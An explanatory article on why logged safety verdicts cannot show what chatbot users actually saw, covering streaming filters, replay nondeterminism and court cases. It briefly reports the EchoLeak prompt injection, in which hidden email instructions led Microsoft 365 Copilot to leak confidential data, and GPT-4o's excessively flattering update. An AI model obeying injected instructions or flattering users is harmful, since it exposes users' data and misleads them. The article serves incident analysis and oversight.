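# Recording what users saw and what safety systems decided in AI deployments

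## What is the difference between a safety verdict and the text a user saw?

An AI chatbot consists of a language model, which writes text a fragment at a time, and the software around it. Some of that software checks what users type and what the model writes back. The company running the chatbot can record the decision from each check. A **safety verdict** is a safety system's recorded decision about a piece of text. It can be a label such as "violence", a score such as 0.82, or an action such as "blocked".

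A company can store every safety verdict without storing any of the text users saw, and nobody can reconstruct that text from the verdicts. A company that does store text needs to know which version it has, because a single reply can exist in three. The **generated text** is what the model produced, before any other component processed it. The **delivered text** is what the server sent to the user's device. The **displayed text** is what appeared on the user's screen, including any words that appeared and then vanished. All three may match, but when they differ, a copy of one is poor evidence of what another contained.

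### From the prompt to the screen

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke. The user types the request into the client, the app or browser page that receives and displays the replies, and the client sends the request to a server.

Before the model answers, the request may go through a guardrail, which is software outside the model that checks inputs or outputs and can block or change them. A guardrail usually contains a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, here kinds of harm. The classifier gives the text a score, which is a number or grade for how likely or severe the harm is. The system acts when the score reaches a set level, called the threshold.

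AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes how Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for renting language models, checks a user's request. To save time, Bedrock tests the request against all the policies in the customer's guardrail at once. If the request fails, Bedrock discards the model's work and returns a stock message from the guardrail's settings, so the user sees text that no model wrote.

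After a request for a joke passes the safety check, the model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or parts of words. With streaming, the server sends the reply piece by piece while the model is still writing. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide to streaming, the joke "Why don't scientists trust atoms? Because they make up everything!" arrives in twelve pieces, starting with "Why", "don't" and "scientists". Without streaming, the server would wait until the joke was finished and send it all at once.

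The guardrail then checks the reply. If the reply passes, Bedrock sends it to the application "without any modifications". If it fails, Bedrock either replaces it with a stock message or masks the offending details, depending on the customer's settings. Streaming complicates this check because, as OpenAI's streaming guide warns, a partial reply is harder to judge than a complete one. By default, Bedrock holds back one or more chunks of a streamed reply and checks them before sending them on, which adds some delay, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Microsoft's Azure cloud also holds text back by default, but customers can choose a faster mode. Microsoft's *Content streaming* warns that in this mode harmful text can reach the screen before the filter flags it.

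Other software may alter the reply after the check. A rewrite layer is any component that changes or replaces the generated text before it reaches the user, such as Bedrock's masking. The server then sends the result to the client. It may also save a copy in a response cache, which stores earlier answers so the server can reuse them without running the model. Finally, the client renders the delivered text, converting it into what the user sees.

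The joke's sixth piece contains a question mark and two line breaks, which the client displays as a gap before the punchline. Rendering changes nothing else. The generated, delivered and displayed texts have the same ten words in the same order, so a copy of one is a copy of all three.

### One reply, three different texts

In an invented case, a tenant asks a housing association's chatbot who deals with broken boilers. The model writes, "Ask for Joan Pratt or write to joan.pratt@example.org." The association has set its guardrail to mask personal details. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes masking as replacing sensitive items with tags such as {NAME} or {EMAIL}, so the server sends "Ask for {NAME} or write to {EMAIL}." The association's web page treats anything in curly brackets as a blank to fill in. It has no values for these two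 blanks, so the tenant sees "Ask for or write to."

The log, a running file in which software notes events as they occur, might record this reply as "sensitive information: masked". That entry is accurate, since the guardrail found personal details in the generated text and masked them. But an investigator who had only the entry would not know that the tenant received a sentence with gaps in it. An investigator who also had the generated text, and assumed the tenant had read it, would be worse off, because that text contains a name and an address that never left the server.

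The text a user saw can differ from the text the safety verdict covered for four reasons: late filters, rewriting, rendering and caching. In the boiler reply, the guardrail added the tags during rewriting, and the web page then dropped them during rendering.

### What a verdict contains

OpenAI offers developers a free classifier for text and images. Its verdict has a field named "flagged", which is true or false for the content as a whole. The verdict also includes a true or false for each of thirteen categories, among them harassment, self-harm and graphic violence, and a score between 0 and 1 for the classifier's confidence that the content belongs in that category. In OpenAI's example, a still from a war film, the violence score is above 0.8.

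These scores do not determine what the user sees. OpenAI tells developers to treat them as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. When a developer requests scores with a reply, the model still writes the reply as usual, and the developer's application must check the scores and then show the reply, withhold it or send it to a human reviewer. If the application streams the reply, the scores arrive only after the full text has been generated. A flagged reply is not necessarily harmful, because an appropriate refusal can be flagged for discussing the harmful thing the user asked for. If the check fails, the developer may receive an error instead of scores.

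The format in Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations* records more about the action taken. For hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, it gives a severity (safe, low, medium or high) and a true-or-false field called "filtered". By default Microsoft filters text at medium severity and above, so a mildly violent reply is labelled "low" and goes through. When the system finds a risk in a model's output, customers can also choose whether it labels the text and lets it pass, which Microsoft calls "annotate", or labels and blocks it, which Microsoft calls "annotate and block". One of Microsoft's sample verdicts has "detected: true" next to "filtered: false" for code that matches a public repository, meaning that the system recognised the code and let it through. It is less clear what the user saw when the verdict is "filtered: true".

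In that sample, Microsoft's server sends the verdict and the reply in the same message. A developer who logs only the verdict fields will have no record of the reply's text. A log can also hold the text without the verdict. AWS warns that if a customer has turned on Bedrock's invocation logs, content blocked by a guardrail will appear there as plain text. Such a log can contain a harmful reply that the guardrail kept from the user, and someone who reads it later without the matching verdict could easily assume the user saw it.

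Running old text through the classifier again is also an unreliable way to fill gaps in the verdicts, because the same text can get a different verdict a few months later. AWS automatically updates the models behind its guardrails. OpenAI plans to upgrade its own continuously and warns that developers who rely on particular scores may have to recalibrate.

### Who controls each stage

Google's AI security guidance, *SAIF risk map components*, treats input handling, the model, output handling and the application as separate components, which can have separate owners. The number of owners depends mostly on how the deployer, the company that offers the chatbot to users, obtained its model. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from CoSAI, an AI security coalition under the standards body OASIS, distinguishes managed apps from apps that a company builds on someone else's platform.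 In managed apps such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, one provider handles nearly everything technical. On platforms such as Bedrock and Azure, the platform owner supplies the computing, access to models and some basic guardrails, and the customer designs the application and its safety systems.

| Stage | Managed app | App built on a platform |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | App provider | Platform, deployer or both |
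| Generation | App provider | Model provider trains the model; platform usually runs it |
| Output check and rewriting | App provider | Platform, deployer or both |
| Sending and caching | App provider | Mainly the deployer |
| Rendering | User's device, running the provider's client | User's device, running the deployer's client |

Under Microsoft's rule of thumb for such arrangements, whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, although an AI provider may let its customer configure some of the controls. With Bedrock's guardrails, for example, Amazon runs the check, and the customer chooses the policies and what happens to text that violates them.

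When a company builds on a platform, two organisations may check the same reply. CoSAI makes the application developer responsible for output filtering and also expects whoever runs the model to monitor and validate outputs. Each may log a verdict. If the application developer rewrites the reply between the two checks, the verdicts apply to different texts, and an investigator who compares them may wrongly conclude that they conflict.

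Platform companies sometimes describe the output they check as if it went straight to the user. Microsoft defines the output it scans as "the final completion returned to the user". But if another company built the app, the completion goes to that company's server first, and Microsoft does not ordinarily see what happens to it there. AWS more precisely describes Bedrock as returning the reply to the application.

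Rendering is the hardest stage for any company to vouch for, because the client runs on the user's phone or laptop, with the user's screen, settings and connection, even though the deployer (or the provider, for a managed app) writes it.

### What an investigator wants to know

After an incident, an investigator wants to establish what the user read, when, for how long, and what the safety system did about it. A verdict helps show what the safety system did. It may also record when the check ran, but not when the words appeared.

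The exact wording can decide a case. CoSAI cites a Canadian airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted the airline's bereavement policy. A log entry showing that the reply had passed checks for hate and violence would not have helped either side. How long the text stays on screen can matter as much. An incorrect medicine dose displayed all afternoon is more serious than one that disappears within a second, even though the generated text, and perhaps the delivered text, would be identical.

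In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that companies store the inputs and outputs of every component by default, so that investigators can work out what each one contributed. The paper covers AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own with tools such as web browsers, but much of its list of what to store also applies to chatbots. The list includes the prompts, the model's output, the outputs of classifiers and other guardrails, and the results that a chatbot interface returns to its users. They also recommend recording timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, and which model or component produced each item.

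With such a record, an investigator could put the generated text, the verdict and the delivered text in order. But the software around the model only returns the text to the client, which still has to display it. To know what was on the screen, an investigator would also need a record from the client, or good reason to think that the client displayed exactly what it received. Displayed text does not prove that anyone read it, since a user may have looked away or scrolled past, but it is the closest evidence of reading that a chatbot can ordinarily record.

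## Why can an incident not be reconstructed from safety verdicts alone?

Reconstructing an incident means establishing from records what happened and in what order. Safety verdicts alone are usually not enough for this, because many different replies can receive the same verdict, and the system can then treat each reply in several ways without changing the log entry. Several sequences of events therefore fit the same entry, and an investigator cannot tell from it which one occurred.

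Many different replies can receive the same verdict, so the verdict alone can't show which one the user saw. If a log stores one of thirteen harm categories, a score from 0.00 to 1.00 and one of three actions, it allows 13 × 101 × 3 = 3,939 different entries. A short reply with two possible wordings in each of twenty places, such as "call" or "ring", has 2^20, or 1,048,576, versions. Even if the classifier spread these versions evenly over every possible entry, about 266 would share each one.

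Replies that share an entry can give opposite advice, because a classifier detects a kind of content and both replies can contain it. A reply that urges a distressed user to call a helpline and one that urges the user to tell nobody may both get a high score for self-harm. OpenAI describes the same problem when it warns that its classifier can flag an appropriate refusal.

### Six histories behind one entry

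In a hypothetical case, a student writes to her university's support chatbot that she feels hopeless. The model writes a reply of 1,500 characters. The log has one line for the exchange: "self-harm, 0.91, filtered". Two weeks later, her family asks the university what the chatbot told her, but the university can't tell from that line, which is consistent with at least six different sequences of events.

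| What the system did | What the student saw |
|---|---|
| The guardrail held the whole reply back, checked it and replaced it. | Only a stock message |
| A late filter, which checks text that is already appearing, removed the reply from the screen. | The first 900 characters for a few seconds, then a stock message |
| A rewrite layer replaced the worrying passages. | A reply that mixed the model's words with others |
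| A fallback model, which steps in when the first model's safety system declines, wrote a new answer. | A different reply altogether |
| The filter was in detect-only mode, so it logged its decision and let the text through. | All 1,500 characters, which stayed in the chat |
| The server sent a signal to remove the reply, but the student's old version of the app ignored it. | The first 900 characters, which stayed in the chat |

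The log entry is the same whether the reply was dangerous or the classifier misjudged a kind and sensible one. If the reply was dangerous, the family would want to know whether the student never saw it, saw part of it briefly, or could have reread it all night. If it was kind and sensible, they might worry instead that she watched it disappear.

Much of the ambiguity comes from the word "filtered". It can mean that the filter decided to remove the reply, that the server withheld it, or that the words disappeared from the screen. More precise fields reduce this ambiguity. In the student's case, Microsoft's separate fields for detecting and filtering would identify detect-only mode, but the other five histories could all still be recorded as "filtered: true".

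### Why a more accurate classifier would not help

Even if a university bought a perfect classifier, one that never misses a dangerous reply and never flags a safe one, the classifier could receive the same 1,500 characters in all six histories. It would then return the same verdict each time.

A safety verdict depends only on the text the classifier checked, while the displayed text also depends on the filter's mode, the rewriting rules, the timing of the check and the version of the app. Improving the classifier makes the verdict a better description of the checked text, but gives an investigator no more information about what happened to that text afterwards. With a perfect classifier, the family would learn whether the model had written something dangerous, but not whether the student had read it.

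The university's own system may allow only one of the six histories. If its guardrail always holds text back until the check is complete, as Bedrock's does by default, and the system has no rewrite layer or fallback model, then "filtered" can only mean that the student saw the stock message. But the university would have to prove from its configuration records that the system was set up this way that night, and it would also need the wording of the stock message then in use.

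The same argument does not work for a reply that passed. If the entry is "self-harm, 0.12, passed", the university may be able to show that the student saw the reply as the model wrote it, but it cannot show what the reply said. This gap is serious because a safety system can miss the text that causes an incident.

EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, let an attacker send an email with hidden instructions that caused Copilot to reveal confidential data. According to Ezell and colleagues, the software around the model neither filtered out the malicious input nor detected the harmful output. A log of safety verdicts from such an attack might therefore contain nothing unusual. Ezell and colleagues write that investigators would need records of the email, the intermediate prompts and Copilot's outputs to diagnose the failure.

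### What the score leaves open

The score of 0.91 is also hard to interpret without knowing which text the classifier checked. It could be the student's message, the first few hundred characters of the reply, the complete reply, or a version that another component had already rewritten. If the classifier ran before the rewriting, it scored words the student may never have seen. If it ran afterwards, the rewriting had failed to remove the problem.

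An investigator also needs the classifier version and the threshold behind each verdict. Suppose the university's threshold was 0.95 until Monday and 0.90 from Tuesday. The same reply, with a score of 0.91, would have passed on Monday and failed on Tuesday. Upgrading the classifier can change the scores themselves, so someone who counted the replies above 0.90 over a year could mistake the effect of an upgrade for a change in the chatbot's replies.

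Finally, the entry may record a decision that the system never carried out. The classifier, the log and the software that removes text are often separate components. If the server logs "filtered" and then loses its connection to the student's phone, the phone will still display the reply.

Fuller records would answer some of these questions. Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report name the exact version of the model and of the system around it. They also want companies to log changes to both, so that investigators can check whether a recent update caused the problem. With such a log, the university could look up which classifier and threshold it was using at one in the morning, but it still wouldn't have the reply.

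### Can the company generate the reply again?

A company that kept the user's message but not the model's reply might run the model on the same message again. Such a replay can be useful, but it is a poor way to recover the original reply.

Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, which is one obstacle to reconstructing an incident. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one, favouring more probable ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same reply.

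Rerunning a prompt often does not reproduce the original reply, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, describes an experiment with a version of Qwen3, a large language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers gave the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different replies. The most common one appeared only 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match in full at most about 8% of the time.

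All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, as far as Feynman's date of birth. From the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The experiment shows that replies can differ even when the software makes no random choices. The difference is harmless here because both answers are correct, but a different word in a medicine dose or a refund policy could matter a good deal.

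Rounding can make the same prompt produce different replies. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects every later token. The reply a user receives can therefore depend on how busy the service was, which an ordinary chat log does not record.

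Engineers can remove this source of variation. When Thinking Machines Lab changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 replies were identical. The change made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown, about 34%, for SGLang, a program for running language models. SGLang also lets developers set a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, for each request. Developers who save the seed can repeat a reply even at a temperature above 0.

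So a company can replay an incident exactly only if it was already using the repeatable version before the incident and kept the seed. It also needs the same processor and software version, since Thinking Machines Lab warns that changing either may change the results.

Reconstructing an incident also requires a record of everything the model read. A model's reply depends on the user's message, the earlier conversation, the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model), and any documents or web pages the software retrieved, all of which can change. In May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Someone who replayed those conversations with a different system prompt might have got ordinary replies and wrongly concluded that the users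 had made up the replies they reported.

The model can change too, sometimes under the same name. Ezell and colleagues also describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Replaying an incident from after that update on an earlier version of GPT-4o would test a model that behaved differently from the one the user had used. Once a provider retires a model, customers ordinarily cannot run it.

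Even if the university overcomes all these obstacles and recovers all 1,500 characters of the reply to the student, it will have only the generated text, not the delivered or displayed text. All six histories in the table will still be possible. To recover the delivered and displayed text, it would also have to replay the guardrail, any rewriting and the behaviour of the student's app, with that night's settings and timing.

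Replay is better suited to finding causes. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 40 of 1,000 replays, investigators learn that it can make the mistake and roughly how often it does so under the test conditions. They can then change the system prompt or the retrieved documents and see whether the number falls. Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep model versions, temperatures and seeds partly for this purpose. Keeping the reply is a far simpler way to establish what one user was told. A 1,500-character reply in plain English takes up about 1.5 kilobytes, usually much less than the prompts and documents needed to generate it again.

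### What have courts relied on?

When a chatbot's words matter in a legal dispute, the parties have generally sought the text of the conversation. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* describes a Washington Post review from August 2026 that found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. The actual number is probably higher, because much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public. Lawyers and police can obtain conversations by searching a phone or by demanding them from the other side or the AI company. They can also get them from a company that reports a user on its own initiative.

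Raine v. OpenAI, Moffatt v. Air Canada and a German case about Google's search engine show what this evidence can look like and why the wording matters. None of these disputes is known to depend on a mismatch between a safety verdict and the text on the screen.

**Raine v. OpenAI.** Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* cites the text of the conversations, which the family found by searching his devices, and scores from OpenAI's moderation system. The complaint is a set of allegations, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

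According to the parents, OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored over 50% and 23 scored over 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April 2025. The parents use these figures to argue that OpenAI's systems had detected a crisis, and they allege that the company never stopped a conversation in response.

The scores are useful for that argument because, if accurate, they show a warning sign that grew over several months. But the totals alone don't show what the flagged messages said, or how many came from Adam and how many from ChatGPT. The figures also imply that 196 flagged messages scored 50% or less, and the passage presenting them gives no threshold to explain why the system flagged those messages.

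The parents allege that the last image Adam uploaded, which showed his preparations for suicide, scored 0% for self-harm, so a reviewer who looked only at flagged items would have missed it. The parents could describe the exchange around that image because they had a record of the conversation.

Both sides base their main arguments on the text of the conversations. The parents quote replies in which, they say, ChatGPT discouraged Adam from letting his family see how distressed he was. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The 377 flagged messages could include both replies that direct a user to seek help and replies that discourage it, so a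 count of flags cannot show which account is fairer.

Even with the text, people can dispute what happened, because a few quotations can misrepresent a long conversation. OpenAI objected that the original complaint used selective portions of the chats, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public cannot read them. The parents present the scores as what OpenAI's systems recorded, but the passage does not explain how the parents obtained them. This matters because a score that OpenAI logged during the conversation is stronger evidence of what its system detected at the time than a score that someone produced later by running the messages through the classifier again, since the classifier may have changed.

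Judges are likely to consider again what ChatGPT's users read. By December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the bereavement-fare dispute mentioned earlier, depended on comparing the chatbot's reply with the airline's policy.

The German case shows most clearly how someone outside a company can prove what its AI displayed. Two related publishing companies complained that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries its search engine generates and shows with search results, falsely linked them to scams and subscription traps. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich issued an interim injunction that temporarily barred Google from repeating most of the statements (LG München I, 2026). Google has said it will appeal, according to Techdirt's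 *Liability stories*.

The publishers first had to show that the summaries had appeared. They said that a search on 20 January 2026 had produced one summary and a search on 26 January another. As evidence, they submitted emails from one man to another with the summaries attached, and a printout of the whole first page of results from a later search. The court mentions no log from Google when discussing this evidence. It left open whether the law would allow Google to dispute that the summaries were displayed by pleading that it did not know, but found the emails and the printout sufficient either way.

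That finding is limited because a German court in interim proceedings requires a party only to make a fact credible, not to prove it fully. Emails and printouts can also be forged, and they exist only when somebody saves a copy. They show what appeared in a few searches, but not how many other people saw the same summary.

The saved copies mattered because the court went through the summaries claim by claim. The 26 January summary included the allegation that one publisher billed people after telephone calls that never took place. That allegation was missing from the 20 January summary, so the publisher needed the later copy to win on it. The publishers also objected to a statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a disreputable way. They lost on that point because the statement appeared in neither summary, and the court treated it as, at most, a conclusion that readers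 might draw.

Repeating the search would not have produced this evidence. Google told the court that the disputed text was no longer available because machine learning had since revised it. The court accepted that the summaries varied and that the disputed ones were no longer appearing, but it was not convinced that they would not reappear. By then, the same search terms were producing summaries with an express warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in a similar context.

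## What happens to text already on the screen when a filter acts late?

Google's disputed summaries changed between searches, but a chatbot's reply can change while the user is still reading it if the company shows text before its filter has finished checking. If the filter then finds a problem, the server can stop sending text but can't take back what the user's device has already received. Those words stay on the screen unless the app retracts them, meaning that it removes or replaces them.

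Cloud companies call a late filter asynchronous because the system shows text without waiting for the check to finish. With a synchronous filter, the system holds text back until the filter has passed it.

### Why show text before checking it?

Checking text before showing it makes the user wait. Suppose a model writes 250 characters a second and a filter needs a fifth of a second for each check. If the system holds back a whole reply of 1,500 characters, the user sees nothing for 6.2 seconds. If it holds back 250 characters at a time, the first words appear after 1.2 seconds and the rest follow in blocks. With a late filter, the first words appear almost at once.

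Users respond to how text appears on the screen. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. When a model had already answered the same question, the site randomly either streamed a fresh answer or showed the stored one all at once. Across 265 texts that visitors saw both ways, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when streamed and 29% when shown all at once. Separately, each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points. A safety filter that holds back a whole reply also makes users wait and then shows them a block of text, so a company has commercial reasons to avoid one, although the study was not about safety filters.

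Most replies are also harmless. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven models. Roughly half the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the replies were harmful. Holding text back to catch those few delays every reply.

A filter may not need the whole reply, however. The classifiers that Mishra and colleagues trained reached about 85–95% of their full-reply score on a standard measure of detection after reading the first 30% of each reply. For a 1,500-character reply, a company could hold back the first 450 characters and then show the rest as the model writes it, but the filter could miss a reply that turns harmful near the end. If the company shows text from the start, the user may have 450 harmful characters on the screen before the filter stops the model.

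Tests of streaming filters measure lateness by position in the text, not by what has appeared on the screen. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) scores a filter on 813 unsafe replies. It counts the filter as on time if it triggers at or before a marked position in the reply, late if it triggers afterwards, and a miss if it never triggers. A trigger counts only after two unsafe predictions in a row. A filter can be on time by this standard even if some of the harmful words have already appeared.

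### How Azure and Bedrock handle a streamed reply

In Azure's default mode, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the service buffers text and releases it in chunks, each after it passes a check. If a chunk fails, the service withholds it and returns an error. Earlier chunks may already be on the screen, so even this mode can leave a user with part of a reply. In the case of the student and the university chatbot, "filtered" would mean that she saw only a stock message if the guardrail held back the entire reply. If it released the reply in chunks, she could have seen part of it.

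In asynchronous mode, Azure sends each token immediately while the filter runs alongside. The filter's verdicts follow in separate messages, which Microsoft calls annotations. If the filter finds a violation, the service sends a signal and stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees this signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. This limits how much more text can arrive but doesn't limit how long text stays on the screen. At 250 characters a second, 1,000 characters arrive in four seconds, but an adult needs about 40 seconds to read them.

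Microsoft once limited the asynchronous mode to approved, trusted customers because some harmful text might get through before the signal (Zarfati, 2023, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*). It now offers the mode to all customers, but recommends the default mode for apps that cannot remove text already shown and for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It suggests the asynchronous mode for internal developer tools and writing assistants.

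A developer may find the asynchronous setting while trying to fix slow streaming. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a programming toolkit, covers the complaint that Azure's text arrives slowly and in big chunks, and lists switching the filter from "Default" to "Asynchronous Filter" among the fixes users have reported. The chunks are big because the default filter checks the text before releasing it, so a developer who switches to smooth the display also changes how much of a harmful reply users can see.

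Amazon's Bedrock offers a similar choice. In its default synchronous mode, the guardrail checks each chunk before releasing it. The chunk size is adjustable for Bedrock's agents, at least, and AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks. A 1,500-character reply would need about 30 checks at that interval and three at an interval of 500, but the larger interval makes the text arrive in larger pieces.

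In Bedrock's asynchronous mode, the guardrail sends chunks as soon as they are available and applies the policies in the background. Once it identifies inappropriate content, it blocks later chunks, according to AWS, but this doesn't change the chunks already sent. Asynchronous mode doesn't support masking, so the housing association that wanted to hide Joan Pratt's name and email address would have to use synchronous mode.

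Azure and Bedrock customers set the mode in different places, so an investigator needs different records for each service. Azure customers choose the mode in a filtering configuration that applies to a whole deployment, so a dated history of configurations would show which mode was running at a given time. Bedrock developers set the mode in each request, and AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* lists it with the guardrail's identifier and version. Two requests from the same app could therefore run in different modes, and only a record of each request would show which mode it used.

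### A blocked stream, message by message

Microsoft publishes a sample of a stream that its asynchronous filter blocked, in which the user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude". The service first sends a verdict that the request is safe. It then sends the lyrics from "Hey" to "better", with each word or punctuation mark in its own message and no verdict attached.

The next item in the stream is an annotation that contains no words. It marks the text from character offset 65 to 1056 as safe in the categories of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A second annotation covers the same range and reports protected material, meaning known text such as song lyrics, with "detected: true" and "filtered: true". It gives "content_filter" as the reason for stopping. A final marker then ends the stream.

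The two annotations are consistent, because the lyrics contain no violence and the filter has recognised them as someone else's work. But a log that kept only the first annotation would show a blocked reply as safe.

Each annotation has three offsets. The start_offset and end_offset mark the text that the verdict covers, and the check_offset marks how much text the service has fully moderated. The check_offset never decreases, and every later annotation must end beyond it. In the "Hey Jude" stream, the verdict covers 991 characters, from offset 65 to offset 1056. The check_offset is also 65 in both annotations, so the service had not fully moderated any of those characters when it rated them safe in four categories.

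In Microsoft's other sample, a harmless answer to "What is color?", the first annotation covers offsets 44 to 198, with the check_offset at 44. The last covers 44 to 571, with the check_offset at 506, and arrives after the message marking the end of the model's answer. The whole answer could have been on the user's screen before the filter issued its final verdict.

Microsoft counts all these offsets from the beginning of the prompt, not of the reply. The number 65 is probably the length of the "Hey Jude" request as software would package it, with its labels and punctuation but without spaces between the fields. The same rule gives 44 for "What is color?", which supports this explanation, but it is still an inference from two samples. The typed request for "Hey Jude" is 33 characters long, so an investigator who worked from the typed words and started counting the reply at 33 would place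 the blocked range 32 characters too late.

The problem is worse if a company deletes prompts for privacy but keeps the offsets. The offsets count the system prompt, earlier messages and retrieved documents, so a reply might begin at 9,000 in one exchange and 14,000 in the next. Without the prompt, an entry such as "14,200 to 14,650" gives the length of a passage, but nobody can reliably find that passage in the saved reply.

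### What three kinds of log would keep

A company that ran the "Hey Jude" stream could log the stream's last status, all its annotations, or the annotations with the words and times.

| What the company logs | What an investigator could learn | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Final status only | A filter stopped the reply. | The category, the words, how many of them the server sent, and when |
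| All annotations | The filter recognised known text. The range it blocked was 991 characters long. | The words and the times |
| All annotations, with text and times | The server sent these words in this order, and the block followed after this many seconds. | Whether the app displayed the words, and whether it later removed them |

The final status is especially weak evidence of what the user saw because Azure uses "content_filter" in both modes. It can follow a reply that the service withheld entirely or one that had almost finished appearing. A normal status is ambiguous too. If the filter is down or too slow, Microsoft completes the request without filtering and reports this in a separate error field, so someone who logs only the status can't tell a reply that passed the filter from one that no filter checked.

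The saved annotations don't show how long the lyrics were available before the block. In the sample, every word message shown has the same creation time, to the second, and the annotations have a zero in that field. To measure the delay, a developer has to add a timestamp as each message arrives.

Saving the text also takes some effort, because the words arrive in separate messages and have to be joined in the log. Journey of the Geek's *The Challenge of Logging Azure OpenAI Stream Completions* (2023) describes a further obstacle for companies that route their requests through Azure's API Management, a gateway that can log traffic centrally. Microsoft advised against logging request or response bodies there when the response was streamed, so a company that followed the advice would have had to capture the text elsewhere, such as in the app.

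Even the fullest of the three logs doesn't record what the app does with text already on the screen. Microsoft tells customers to write their own code for removing that text, and the sample stream contains no instruction to do so. One app might clear the lyrics and show an apology, while another might stop and leave most of a song on the screen until the user closes the page. The server's record would be the same in both cases, because "filtered: true" means only that the service blocked the text and ended the stream.

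### Answers that vanished from DeepSeek

Many people first saw a retraction in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became popular outside China. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, reported that the chatbot would start displaying information about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then delete it and suggest talking about something else.

In *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, Li (2025) tested DeepSeek more systematically in Chinese and English. When asked in English about the "reeducation camps" in Xinjiang, DeepSeek gave a 677-word answer with terms such as "mass detention" and deleted it two seconds later. An 800-word history of Tibet disappeared just as quickly.

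Other answers disappeared before they were complete. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a request for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. Several scientists' names appeared first, but the entire text vanished when the letters "Liu" began to appear, apparently for Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned writer who won the Peace Prize. China Media Project saw a later version of the model write about protests in the city of Jiangyou before the whole answer disappeared.

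These accounts are consistent with a late filter, but they come from people who saw only the screen and could not tell which component ordered the deletion. DeepSeek did not answer questions from Reporters Without Borders about its moderation. The accounts also do not show what the company's logs contain. A log that stored only the final version of the conversation would contain a stock message in place of the 677 words.

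The evidence of what appeared on screen came from users. Futurism's *I'm Sorry Dave* relied on a Reddit user's screen recording of a vanishing answer about the "Tank Man" photograph. Li advised readers to save DeepSeek's English answers quickly. Few people would think to record an ordinary conversation about medicine or money before anything went wrong.

### Does brief exposure matter?

The two seconds in Li's account began when the answer was complete, so most of the text had been visible for longer. Suppose DeepSeek took 20 seconds to write the 677 words. The opening would have been on the screen for 22 seconds and the last word for two. Someone who read four words a second from the start would have read about 88 words, roughly an eighth of the answer. A single figure for "exposure" hides the difference between the opening and the end, and whether that matters depends on where the harmful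 words were.

How well retraction works also depends on the kind of harm. It probably works best on long text that a user would have to study or return to, such as a mistaken explanation of a refund policy. It helps less with a short instruction like "Take eight tablets" or a sentence that encourages self-harm, because a user can read either in about a second and may act on it after it disappears.

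If text is dangerous because someone can keep it, displaying it for a few seconds may be as harmful as displaying it for an afternoon. A person who wants instructions for a weapon can take a screenshot, and the people most motivated to use the instructions are also the most likely to save them. A private address or telephone number is short enough to remember.

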